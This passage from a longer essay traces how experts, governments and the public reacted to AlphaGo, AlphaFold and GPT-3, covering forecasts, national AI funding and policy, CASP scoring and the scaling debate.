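Nature received DeepMind's paper on 11 November 2015, 33 days after the last game, and accepted it 55 days later, on 5 January 2016. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the result on 27 January, 22 days after the paper was accepted and 110 days after the last game. The people outside DeepMind who knew before then included Fan Hui, Manning and, according to Chouard (2016), in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, a Nature editor who had watched AlphaGo beat a professional.

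Specialists responded within a day of the announcement. Nobody quoted in Conn (2016), *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, doubted that the result was real. Francesca Rossi of IBM had not expected it so soon and thought the techniques general enough for uses beyond games. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was impressed but could not yet say whether it was as big an event as Deep Blue's win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

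Experts were less sure what AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui implied for its next match, which DeepMind had already arranged with Lee Sedol for March. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written the program that solved draughts, told Nature that a machine might beat the top players within a year or two. But he would bet on Lee Sedol in March, according to Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who had heard more than most about AlphaGo, gave each side a 50% chance. Jaeho Yang of the Korean Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) thought the computer might take one or two games, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*. In comments that Manning published with the October games, Hajin Lee doubted that AlphaGo was strong enough for the best players, even after seeing the game records.

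Lee Sedol was the most confident. At a press conference on 22 February, he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). He thought AlphaGo had played slightly below his level in the October games and had not had time to improve since. He was less sure that he would win a match a year or two later.

Lee Sedol may have been right about the October program. But DeepMind had kept improving AlphaGo for five months, so outsiders were comparing him with an outdated version. Any laboratory result that takes months to publish has the same problem, however carefully outsiders read the paper. Even DeepMind underestimated its program. After the match, Google wrote that the result had come "to everyone's surprise, including ours".

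### Seoul, March 2016

The first game began on 9 March, and anyone could watch it online. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) reported the result that day, by which time more than 1.2 million people had tuned in on YouTube. The public had learned of AlphaGo's win in the autumn 110 days after DeepMind did, but learned of the win in Seoul at the same time as DeepMind. Within hours, the professional Michael Redmond, one of the commentators, said on air that since it had happened once it would probably happen again.

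AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games. According to DeepMind's data, a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing its 37th move in the second game. Commentators suspected that some of AlphaGo's moves were errors, but later saw that they had worked. Lee Sedol won the fourth game on 13 March with an equally improbable move, then lost the fifth on 15 March, making the final score 4–1 to AlphaGo. One of his two predictions had been a 4–1 win for himself. After the match he still thought that humans had a good chance, according to *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (Janjevic, 2016).

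That hope lasted until May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, 3–0. By October DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

Observers agreed on the score but not on what it meant for AI. After the first game Bart Selman, another AI researcher, told Conn that progress in the field was clearly accelerating. In the article the Deccan Herald reprinted, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that AlphaGo could not transfer its skill even to Go with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where people need a few. Both were right about AlphaGo, but they differed about whether the method would work elsewhere, much as vision researchers had in Florence.

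### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would put one trillion won, about $860 million, into AI by 2020. She called the country lucky that, thanks to the "AlphaGo shock", it had "learned the importance of AI before it is too late", according to Nature's report of the speech, quoted in Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*.

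Two days is too short to design a research programme, and the announcement partly repackaged existing plans. The total included money the government had already budgeted. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that the science ministry meant to support a research centre that several private companies were already setting up near Seoul. Some academics complained that the money was going to industry, according to Nature extracts in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*.

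The government's delay was two days if measured to the speech, and longer if measured to new money reaching a laboratory. Still, the match seems to have changed what politicians cared about. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase after the match, and that officials had paid it little attention before. More than three years later, the Government of South Korea's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) still described Lee Sedol's defeat as perhaps just the beginning of AI.

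The government responded mostly to the spectacle of the match and a fear of falling behind. Nature described a shocked public and newspapers worried that the country was losing ground in a crucial industry. The win over Fan Hui, which DeepMind had announced seven weeks before the match, had already shown that the method worked, but it did not lead to a fund.

### Was it China's "Sputnik moment"?

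Writers on Chinese AI often compare AlphaGo to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, whose launch by the Soviet Union in October 1957 alarmed the United States and led to the creation of NASA. The Chinese response they have in mind is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. It aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

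The comparison with Sputnik comes largely from two professors who had advised on China's AI plan and spoke anonymously to The New York Times. According to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), they called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. The claim grew as others repeated it. Quartz, summarising the newspaper in July 2017, wrote that the Go defeats had "played a role" in the plan. The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) said the games had galvanised politicians. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, later wrote that AlphaGo taught China that AI would decide economic and military superiority.

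Writers also disagree about which match mattered. The Council on Foreign Relations points to Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, while the South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* points to Ke Jie's in 2017.

Kai-Fu Lee, who was running a venture capital fund in Beijing at the time, writes in *AI Superpowers* that more than 280 million Chinese people watched the 2016 games and that the country caught AI fever "overnight". Google put the number watching live streams in China in the tens of millions, though the two figures may count different things. Lee was an investor describing a boom in his own market, and even he concedes that the excitement did not quite match America's reaction to Sputnik.

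Ding, then at Oxford, calls the 2016 match one turning point but rejects the idea that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan. Comparing the dates of the earlier policies he lists with those of the matches helps test the claim that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The government launches "Internet Plus", a digital economy programme that it later ties to AI |
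| March 2016 | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** |
| April 2016 | Three ministries release a robotics plan that includes AI |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year "Internet Plus" and AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government names 15 science "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| Late 2016 | A five-year plan for new industries lists AI sixth among 69 tasks |
| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" becomes the 16th megaproject |
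| March 2017 | The premier's annual report mentions AI for the first time |
| May 2017 | **AlphaGo beats Ke Jie** |
| July 2017 | The State Council releases its AI plan |

Officials had almost certainly drafted most of the robotics plan before the match in Seoul. If Lee Sedol's defeat had changed the government's mind overnight, AI should have been on the July 2016 list of megaprojects. It was added in February 2017, which would fit a slower reaction to the match. Ke Jie's defeat cannot have started the process, because AI was already a megaproject by then and the State Council finished its plan only about six weeks after the last game. The 2016 match may well have raised the priority of AI, which was already on the government's agenda, but that is a smaller effect than Sputnik had.

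The opening section of China's 2017 AI plan, translated in full in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), gives international competition, national security, economic growth and problems such as an ageing population as reasons for the plan. It does not mention Go, and it counts the three-year AI plan of 2016 among the foundations China already had. This too is evidence against an AlphaGo effect, but it is weak, since a cabinet document would be unlikely to name a board game as its motive. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes the plan as a product of ordinary central planning and of a science ministry with waning influence that used AI to stay relevant.

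The plan acknowledges that China trailed a rival, lacked major original results and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. It gives little special attention to AlphaGo's method, which appears only in a long list of technologies that also includes swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing.

### Washington, October 2016

The White House published its first reports on AI seven months after the match in Seoul. The main one, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The White House had announced the public workshops for the report in May 2016, two months after the match, so the match could have affected the timing. But the council attributed recent progress to larger datasets, better algorithms and faster computers. It cited the falling error rates in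 the ImageNet contest as an example of a pace that had surprised experts. AlexNet produced the largest single drop, in 2012. That result won over vision researchers within a year or two, but it took four years to become part of the evidence in a White House report.

The American reports then became evidence for other governments, which could react to them without forming any view of AlphaGo itself. Ding finds signs that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a reference point for their own, and the State Council's plan lists the release of AI strategies by the major developed countries as one of its reasons.

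## AlphaFold, 2018 to 2021: specialists saw the advance and still misjudged its pace

After Go, DeepMind turned to biology, and in 2018 its program AlphaFold came first in a contest for programs that predict the shapes of proteins. The specialists at the contest noticed the advance at once and judged its size fairly well. One of them also published a forecast for the next few years, which greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

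### Predicting the shape of a protein

Proteins do most of the work inside cells. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape takes experiments, such as firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which can last for years and still fail. Because the order determines the shape, a program should be able to predict the shape from the order. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes half a century of attempts to write that program.

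In the early 1990s several teams reported success in predicting protein shapes, but some may have already known the answers. In response, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others founded CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not published, or are still working out, and release their sequences over several months. Teams have about three weeks to return a prediction, according to the review *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021). Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental shapes. As in ImageNet, the entrants can't see the answers, but CASP also hides the entrants' names from the assessors.

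To score a prediction, a computer lays it over the experimental shape as closely as it can and measures how far each amino acid is from its true position. The main score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a program places 60 of them within 1 Å, 110 within 2 Å, 150 within 4 Å and 180 within 8 Å. The percentages are 30, 55, 75 and 90, and the score is their average, 62.5.

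Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 contest, give a rough guide to the scores. Random guesses score about 20. A score of 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

### CASP13, December 2018

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had entered his own program, reviewed the thirteenth contest in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). Scores on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, had barely moved for about ten years before 2012, then rose. AlQuraishi used the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016 as a baseline. In 2018 the second-placed team, led by Yang Zhang, improved by almost exactly that amount, and AlphaFold improved by about 1.8 times as much. AlQuraishi warned that the baseline rested on very few contests and that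 the proteins are harder in some years than in others.

AlphaFold's method grew out of academic work. Biologists can line up the versions of a protein that occur in many species and look for amino acids that change together. If a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one and the first mutates to negative, the second will often mutate to positive, because otherwise the protein might not hold together. Amino acids that change together are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein. By 2016 researchers were using convolutional networks to turn these patterns into maps of which amino acids touch, and separate programs then folded a model of the chain to fit the map.

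DeepMind changed both steps. For each pair of amino acids, its network estimated the probability of every possible distance between them, where most earlier networks had estimated only whether they touched. DeepMind then combined the probabilities into a smooth function that was lower when the distances in a model were likelier. The program adjusted the model in small steps until the function stopped falling. Halfway through the contest, DeepMind found that this worked as well as the elaborate folding programs everyone relied on. Jinbo Xu of the University of Chicago had independently begun predicting distances, but he kept only the likeliest distance for each pair. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's gain came from ideas like these and half from skilled engineering.

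He also described his colleagues' reaction. At first they feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them with a brilliant insight. They were relieved to find that its ideas were close to their own, and then slightly belittled the result as an incremental step that Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, had paid for.

This is one participant's impression, though AlQuraishi counted himself among those who reacted this way. He had arrived feeling melancholy, and his own program had done badly. There was also some reason to belittle the result. AlphaFold made the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins, and Lupas and colleagues, who admire DeepMind's later work, call its 2018 performance "more incremental than transformational".

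### A forecast of four years

AlQuraishi thought that if the trend continued, with AlphaFold's jump included, programs might reach an average score of about 85 in two more contests, or four years. They would then get a protein's overall shape right, though not every detail. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, because laboratories were not finding new protein structures at an increasing rate. He suspected that some people had left the meeting too optimistic. He argued that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, so its engineering might not produce a second jump.

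The second jump came at the very next contest, CASP14. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi compared the result with what he had expected.

| AlQuraishi's expectation | When he held it | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of about 85 in 2022, if the trend held | 2018, published then | Median of 92.4 |
| Typical error of 4 Å in 2022 | 2018, as he recalled it in 2020 | 1.6 Å |
| Most proteins above 90 by the late 2020s | 2018, as he recalled it in 2020 | More than half above 90 |
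| Median of about 80 at CASP14 | 2020, shortly before he saw the scores | Median of 92.4 |

AlQuraishi wrote down the second and third expectations only after the result. People misremember their forecasts, but usually in their own favour, and these make him look worse. The last row is the best evidence of under-reaction, because he made that guess after hearing that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, and it was still 12 points too low.

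His forecast was about right for every group except DeepMind. He noted that the next-best group in 2020 was roughly on course for an error of 4 Å by 2022. Academic teams had quickly taken up AlphaFold's ideas, and one of them, led by David Baker, had beaten the 2018 version with a smaller network. DeepMind had meanwhile abandoned its 2018 design. John Jumper, who led the project, told Nature that the team had tried to build on that version but stopped making progress (*DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, reprinted in Scientific American).

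AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to go from the aligned sequences to the positions of the atoms, so training can adjust every part of it to improve the final shape. The first version had learned only to predict distances. AlphaFold 2 also works in rounds, using its draft of the shape to decide which sequences to focus on, then using those sequences to improve the draft. AlQuraishi knew one of the main ideas, going straight from sequence to shape, as well as anyone. He had published a network that did this before the 2018 contest, where it performed badly.

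In Go, Yamashita extended the past trend in programs' strength and missed the date by only a year. The same approach underestimated the pace of progress on proteins because the trend came from one family of methods and DeepMind switched to another. AlQuraishi had acknowledged this dependence on methods in his caveat about new ideas, but he expected a shortage of new ideas to slow progress and did not consider that they might arrive within two years.

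### An equal advance that drew few headlines

AlphaFold's first win was in the news in 2018. AlQuraishi doubted that an academic team would have had the same coverage for the same gain, and his evidence was CASP12 in 2016. Accuracy had risen about as much between the 2014 and 2016 contests as it did with AlphaFold, and from a lower starting point, which arguably made it harder. Academic groups were responsible, and the advance "generated few if any headlines". (It could match AlphaFold's gain and still leave AlphaFold at 1.8 times the average because the gain in 2014 was small.)

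In his second essay, AlQuraishi says his field's closest equivalent to AlexNet's win in the ImageNet contest was a 2016 paper by Xu, the first to show that deep learning made a real difference to protein prediction. The press was about two years late in recognising that advance, though it covered DeepMind's arrival on time.

AlQuraishi was relying on his memory of the coverage and did not count articles. Reporters had noticed CASP before. In 1997 the New York Times covered the second contest under the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". They also had good reasons besides the size of the gain to be interested in DeepMind. A team of about ten people, new to the subject and backed by the company whose program had beaten Lee Sedol, had won at its first attempt, which suggested that more might follow. AlQuraishi also attributes some of the coverage to DeepMind's publicity. Still, a reader who judged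 the field's progress by headlines would have missed the contest that showed it was advancing again.

### Three months in private

The CASP14 assessors saw AlphaFold 2's predictions under the name "group 427", before anyone officially knew they were DeepMind's. At an online meeting of organisers and assessors in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow".

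Lupas's laboratory in Tübingen could check whether Group 427 had cheated, because it was studying a protein whose structure nobody knew. It had collected X-ray data on the protein, which comes from a heat-loving microbe, but had failed for almost a decade to turn the data into a structure, because that requires a fairly accurate model to start from. Group 427's model scored about 80, against about 55 for the next best, and the laboratory used it to solve the structure in half an hour. By then most people had guessed that the group was DeepMind, Lupas told Nature.

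The organisers posted the rankings around midday on 30 November, a few hours before the conference opened online. Researchers began sharing the chart on Twitter almost immediately, according to Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of that week. AlphaFold 2 had made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 proteins. On moderately difficult ones it scored around 90, while the best of the other teams typically scored 75. Only five of its 93 predictions fell below 70. The assessors had found that year's proteins the hardest so far, though some people on social media suspected they had been easy.

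Nature published its report the same day and quoted Moult as saying, "In some sense the problem is solved." The report therefore came within hours of the announcement, but more than three months after the August meeting. DeepMind must have known even earlier, though only from its own tests.

Hardly any specialists belittled the result this time. AlQuraishi thought most people at the conference agreed that the problem was solved for single proteins, and that agreement was strongest among the researchers whose work the result made obsolete. On Twitter, opinion was more mixed among people further from the field. In a poll he ran there, which he called very unscientific, about 80% of the biologists who answered were pretty or very excited and about 10% were unimpressed. The Oxford student, who had chosen structure prediction for a doctorate believing a solution was years away, wrote within days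 about perhaps having to change topic.

### From announcement to use

For more than seven months after that, biologists could not use AlphaFold 2, even if they believed it worked. DeepMind gave so little detail in its conference talk that AlQuraishi, who had praised the company's openness in 2018, complained that it "barely resembled a methods talk". More than a third of the audience's written questions were about whether DeepMind would release the code. The Oxford student feared that DeepMind might keep the program private and sell access, and thought a full paper might take more than a year.

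DeepMind published the paper and the code in July 2021 and began a free database of predicted structures. The database grew to more than 200 million structures, over a thousand times the roughly 170,000 that experimenters had published by the time of CASP14. Tobin Sosnick, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, dates the program's full impact from the 2021 release. In *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker...* (2023), he writes that he hears the phrase "I alphafolded it" almost every day. Sosnick co-supervised Jumper's doctorate, so he is not a neutral witness, but other evidence supports his account.

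CASP organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that 110 research groups from 22 countries entered the 2024 contest, CASP16, and that the large majority of their methods, especially the more successful ones, included a version of AlphaFold. By September 2025, a search of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for "deep learning" together with "protein structure" found more than 3,500 results.

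Biologists were using AlphaFold before the field awarded prizes for it. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Jumper won the Lasker Award in 2023 and a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024, as the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025) notes. The Nobel came about four years after CASP14, and dating recognition by it would put recognition three years after biologists had started using AlphaFold as a verb.

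Drug companies' response is harder to trace. In 2018 AlQuraishi harshly criticised them, writing that a protein's shape matters far more to a drug company than to Alphabet, yet firms with hundreds of thousands of employees had put almost nothing into methods for predicting it. For CASP16 in 2024, Roche and Idorsia gave the organisers 228 unpublished structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, the first test sets CASP had received from drug companies. AlQuraishi did not expect AlphaFold 2 to change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost of developing a drug comes at later stages.

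### Was the problem solved?

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 as a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge, and many press reports said that it had solved "protein folding". The usual objection is that folding is a process, whereas AlphaFold 2 predicts the final structure and reveals little about how the chain reaches it or how the finished protein moves. The Oxford student made this point within days, saying that DeepMind had solved structure prediction for a very large number of proteins, but not folding.

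AlphaFold 2 also needed related sequences to compare, so it might do worse on proteins that engineers invent. It struggled with proteins whose shape depends on others bound to them. Chemists designing drugs often need accuracy better than 1 Å where the drug attaches, and need to see the protein with the drug in place, but AlphaFold 2 was trained to predict the structures of proteins on their own.

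AlQuraishi accepted nearly all of this and still defended the word "solved", although he wished that nobody had used it. His defence rests on a distinction between scientific and engineering problems. Before 2020 nobody knew whether any method could predict a protein's shape from its sequence, or whether finding one would take a year or a century. Afterwards, he argued, experts knew what had to be done for most of the remaining cases, even if some would take more work than the original problem. He made a firm exception for the process of folding, and a tentative one for proteins that switch between several shapes. Lupas and colleagues similarly thought the program had solved the basic problem for most proteins, and called it the first step on a new path rather than the last step on the old one.

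Later contests have largely supported the narrow claim. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, including Moult, say that AlphaFold 2 "largely solved" the shapes of single proteins. Scores for single proteins hardly rose between 2022 and 2024, probably because the predictions already agree with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. AlQuraishi had also predicted that groups of proteins bound together would be an easier step than single proteins had been. Accuracy on those groups rose sharply in 2022 but has not yet reached that of experiments.

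Progress elsewhere has been much slower. For RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds, neural networks in 2024 did no better than older methods, and both did badly unless they had a similar known structure to copy. The assessors counted five partial successes among ten targets with more than one shape, and only one of the five accurately predicted a shape nobody had seen before.

The results for drug design were mixed. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 version, placed drug-like molecules on proteins with a median error of just over 1 Å, so about half of its answers were good enough for a chemist. These were well-studied proteins, however, and accuracy falls sharply on unfamiliar ones. Predicting how strongly each molecule binds went worse. The organisers scored those predictions with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of molecules:

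τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The result was 0.42. Ignoring ties, that means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% from guessing. Showing the entrants the true structures did not help, so a lack of accurate structure predictions was not what had held them back.

The organisers blame much of the shortfall on a lack of data, since laboratories have published far fewer structures of RNA, or of proteins with drugs attached, than of proteins alone. OpenBind, a British project, aims to produce 500,000 structures in five years, each showing a protein with a drug-like molecule attached. In August 2026 it released 717 for testing prediction programs, as Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*.

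Specialists who predict the structures of single proteins now mostly refine methods that already work. At CASP17, in Rome in November 2026, a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first by running several prediction programs and choosing among their answers, according to Mao and Yang (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that even general-purpose AI agents that write and run code can now predict structures reasonably well, although their accuracy drops sharply without access to databases of known sequences and structures.

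## GPT-3, 2020: a paper that specialists shrugged at until people could try the model

GPT-3 is a language model that the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI described in a paper on 28 May 2020. It could translate, answer questions and do simple sums without being trained specifically for any of those tasks. Some specialists dismissed it as an old model made bigger. Others expected to dismiss it too, but changed their minds when they could type in their own requests. In December the paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS.

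Protein researchers had agreed on how to score a prediction long before AlphaFold. Language researchers had dozens of benchmarks, but these compared systems one task at a time, and GPT-3 was new because a single model could attempt nearly all of them.

### What the paper reported

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its design is almost the same as that of GPT-2, the 2019 model that OpenAI had released in stages for fear of misuse, but it has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many.

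The usual way to make a language model do a particular job was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that job. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried few-shot learning instead. The user writes a prompt, the text that the model has to continue, made up of some solved examples and one unsolved one:

> France: Paris. Spain: Madrid. Lithuania: Vilnius. Brazil:

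If the model continues with "Brasília", the examples were enough to specify the task. The model's weights do not change, so nothing carries over to the next prompt. Brown and colleagues typically gave 10 to 100 examples, but also tested the model with one example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

Naming capital cities is a poor test, because the answers are all over the internet. A better test was a puzzle in which the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Its training text can't have contained many such puzzles, so the examples in the prompt must have helped.

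The paper also tested an idea about size. Earlier work had suggested that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as developers spend more computation on training. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the trend held with at most a slight departure. The fitted curve was

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.9.

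A tenfold increase in cost reduced the error by only a tenth, but some abilities improved far more abruptly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions right about half the time and three-digit ones less than 10% of the time, while GPT-3 scored 100% and 80%. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

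In another experiment, Americans judged whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. They were right 52% of the time about GPT-3's articles (guessing would give 50%) and 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model.

Sceptics could also find reasons for doubt in the paper. Fine-tuned models still held the record on many benchmarks. GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a far smaller Google model from 2018, on only four of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. It was only a little better than guessing on a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another. The tests were also not blind, unlike those of ImageNet and CASP. OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text, but a bug in its filter left some in, and training again would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that the leak made little difference on most benchmarks,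 but at first outsiders had to rely on that estimate.

### "Just a bigger GPT-2"

Within days of the release, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked in machine learning and had written a lot about GPT-2, called GPT-3 "a disappointing paper". The blogger argued that GPT-2 had been a real advance because people had not known what a much larger transformer could do. By 2020 they did, and other groups had already built models with up to 17 billion parameters.

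The post's more interesting criticism was of few-shot learning. Nostalgebraist argued that if GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt, its scores should have kept rising with more examples. In the paper's SuperGLUE graph, scores rose with the first example and then stayed nearly flat. For arithmetic, OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in each prompt, and he asked what the fiftieth could teach that the first 49 had not. He reasoned that either the model had learned arithmetic during training and the examples taught it nothing, or it could work out the rules of an unfamiliar system from the examples, which would be astonishing in a language model and needed better evidence. He later proposed testing whether the model could do made-up kinds of arithmetic about as well as the real one.

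He was more impressed by an experiment that got little attention in the paper. OpenAI gave the model definitions of six invented words, such as "farduddle", and asked it for a sentence using each. The model succeeded every time, but OpenAI had not tried a larger sample.

Readers of the post disagreed in the comments. In the most popular comment, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that scale would bring more general abilities and the GPT-3 paper had confirmed it. Another commenter, dxu, pointed out that on several tasks the smaller models had done no better than chance and the largest had suddenly improved, so flat results up to 13 billion parameters were little guide to how larger models would perform. Those jumps looked like noise to nostalgebraist, who added that he would have predicted better scores by extending earlier results. dxu replied that a forecast of "better"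 was too vague to test.

### "The Scaling Hypothesis"

The best-known case for the other side was *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern first published in 2020 and has edited since. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that can be scaled up, training larger versions on more data will produce more sophisticated behaviour, without a new invention for each ability.

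Gwern thought GPT-3 was good evidence that models would keep improving as they grew, because so much about it was crude. The design was two years old, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, mostly from the internet. It learned from examples in its prompt even though nothing in it was designed for that, and loss was still falling on the same trend as models grew. Gwern had expected the gains from size to be running out by about 100 billion parameters. He also thought the model was cheap by government standards, so somebody could afford one a hundred or a thousand times larger.

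His argument also explains why a model's average error can hide an ability. Suppose one model guesses at random whether to write "he" or "she" about a woman called Janelle, and another always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference, but pronouns make up so little of a text that the second model's average error is less than 0.02 bits per character lower, out of a total of one or two. Errors of logic or common sense are rarer still, so a model could become much better at reasoning while its average error barely changed.

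The two writers agreed on more than their titles suggest. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist accepts that the loss will keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities. He doubts that each affordable increase in size makes a model much more intelligent, and thinks that larger models mostly do more reliably what small ones already do inconsistently. He also argues that testing a model with prompts understates its abilities. Because the model learned to continue text by people of every level of competence, it will sometimes continue a badly chosen prompt with a mistake that a person might plausibly have made. He insisted that he had called the paper disappointing, not the model.

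Others thought GPT-3 was simply on trend. Scores on the Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction, had been improving for years, and someone who extended the line could see GPT-3 as only a year or two early. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier reaches a similar figure using a different method. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another laboratory would have found either a comparable model or the scaling trend about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

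The trend view is right about average error, which the formula predicted closely. But nobody could tell from that curve how large a model would have to be to start adding three-digit numbers, and Gwern knew of no one who had forecast it.

### Was disappointment the consensus?

Gwern (2022) writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper appeared "to no fanfare and much scoffing" and that the consensus was disappointment. This is one man's recollection from two years later, and he had held the view that turned out to be right.

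Documents from 2020 partly support this account. The blogger minimaxir, who had built popular tools for GPT-2, wrote in July that there had not been much hype after the announcement, apart from a few blogs. Some specialists had also said in print that the gains from larger models were running out. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues quote a paper from earlier in 2020 which noted that doubling a model's size had gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and concluded that further expansion was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous LAMBADA record by 18 points.

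But nostalgebraist's own post drew many downvotes and mostly critical replies. This is evidence against a consensus, though the post's readers were on LessWrong, a forum where people already took advanced AI seriously.

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, and their memories of the period differed. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, remembered a common assumption that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Thomas McCoy of Yale compared the GPT-3 paper to the last episode of a hit television series, which everyone had just seen and was gossiping about. Both memories can be accurate if specialists read the paper at once but disagreed about it. In that case, the delay was mainly in interpreting the paper, which is closer to the doubts about AlexNet than to a failure to notice it.

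### The summer of demonstrations

| Date | Event | Time since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | OpenAI posts the paper | none |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens the model to approved users | 14 days |
| 19 July 2020 | OpenAI's chief executive calls the hype "way too much" | 52 days |
| 22 September 2020 | OpenAI announces a licence for Microsoft | 117 days |
| December 2020 | The paper wins its award; DeepMind finishes a rival model in private | 6 to 7 months |
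| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes the rival model | about 18 months |
| May 2022 | Meta releases a deliberate copy of GPT-3 | about 23 months |

On 11 June OpenAI (2020) launched an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software could send text to the company's computers and get the model's continuation back. Anyone could apply to join the test, but OpenAI chose whom to admit. It explained that the API would earn money, that few customers could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off people who misused the API but could not do so if it gave the model away. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* and The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported the launch that day as business news about a product.

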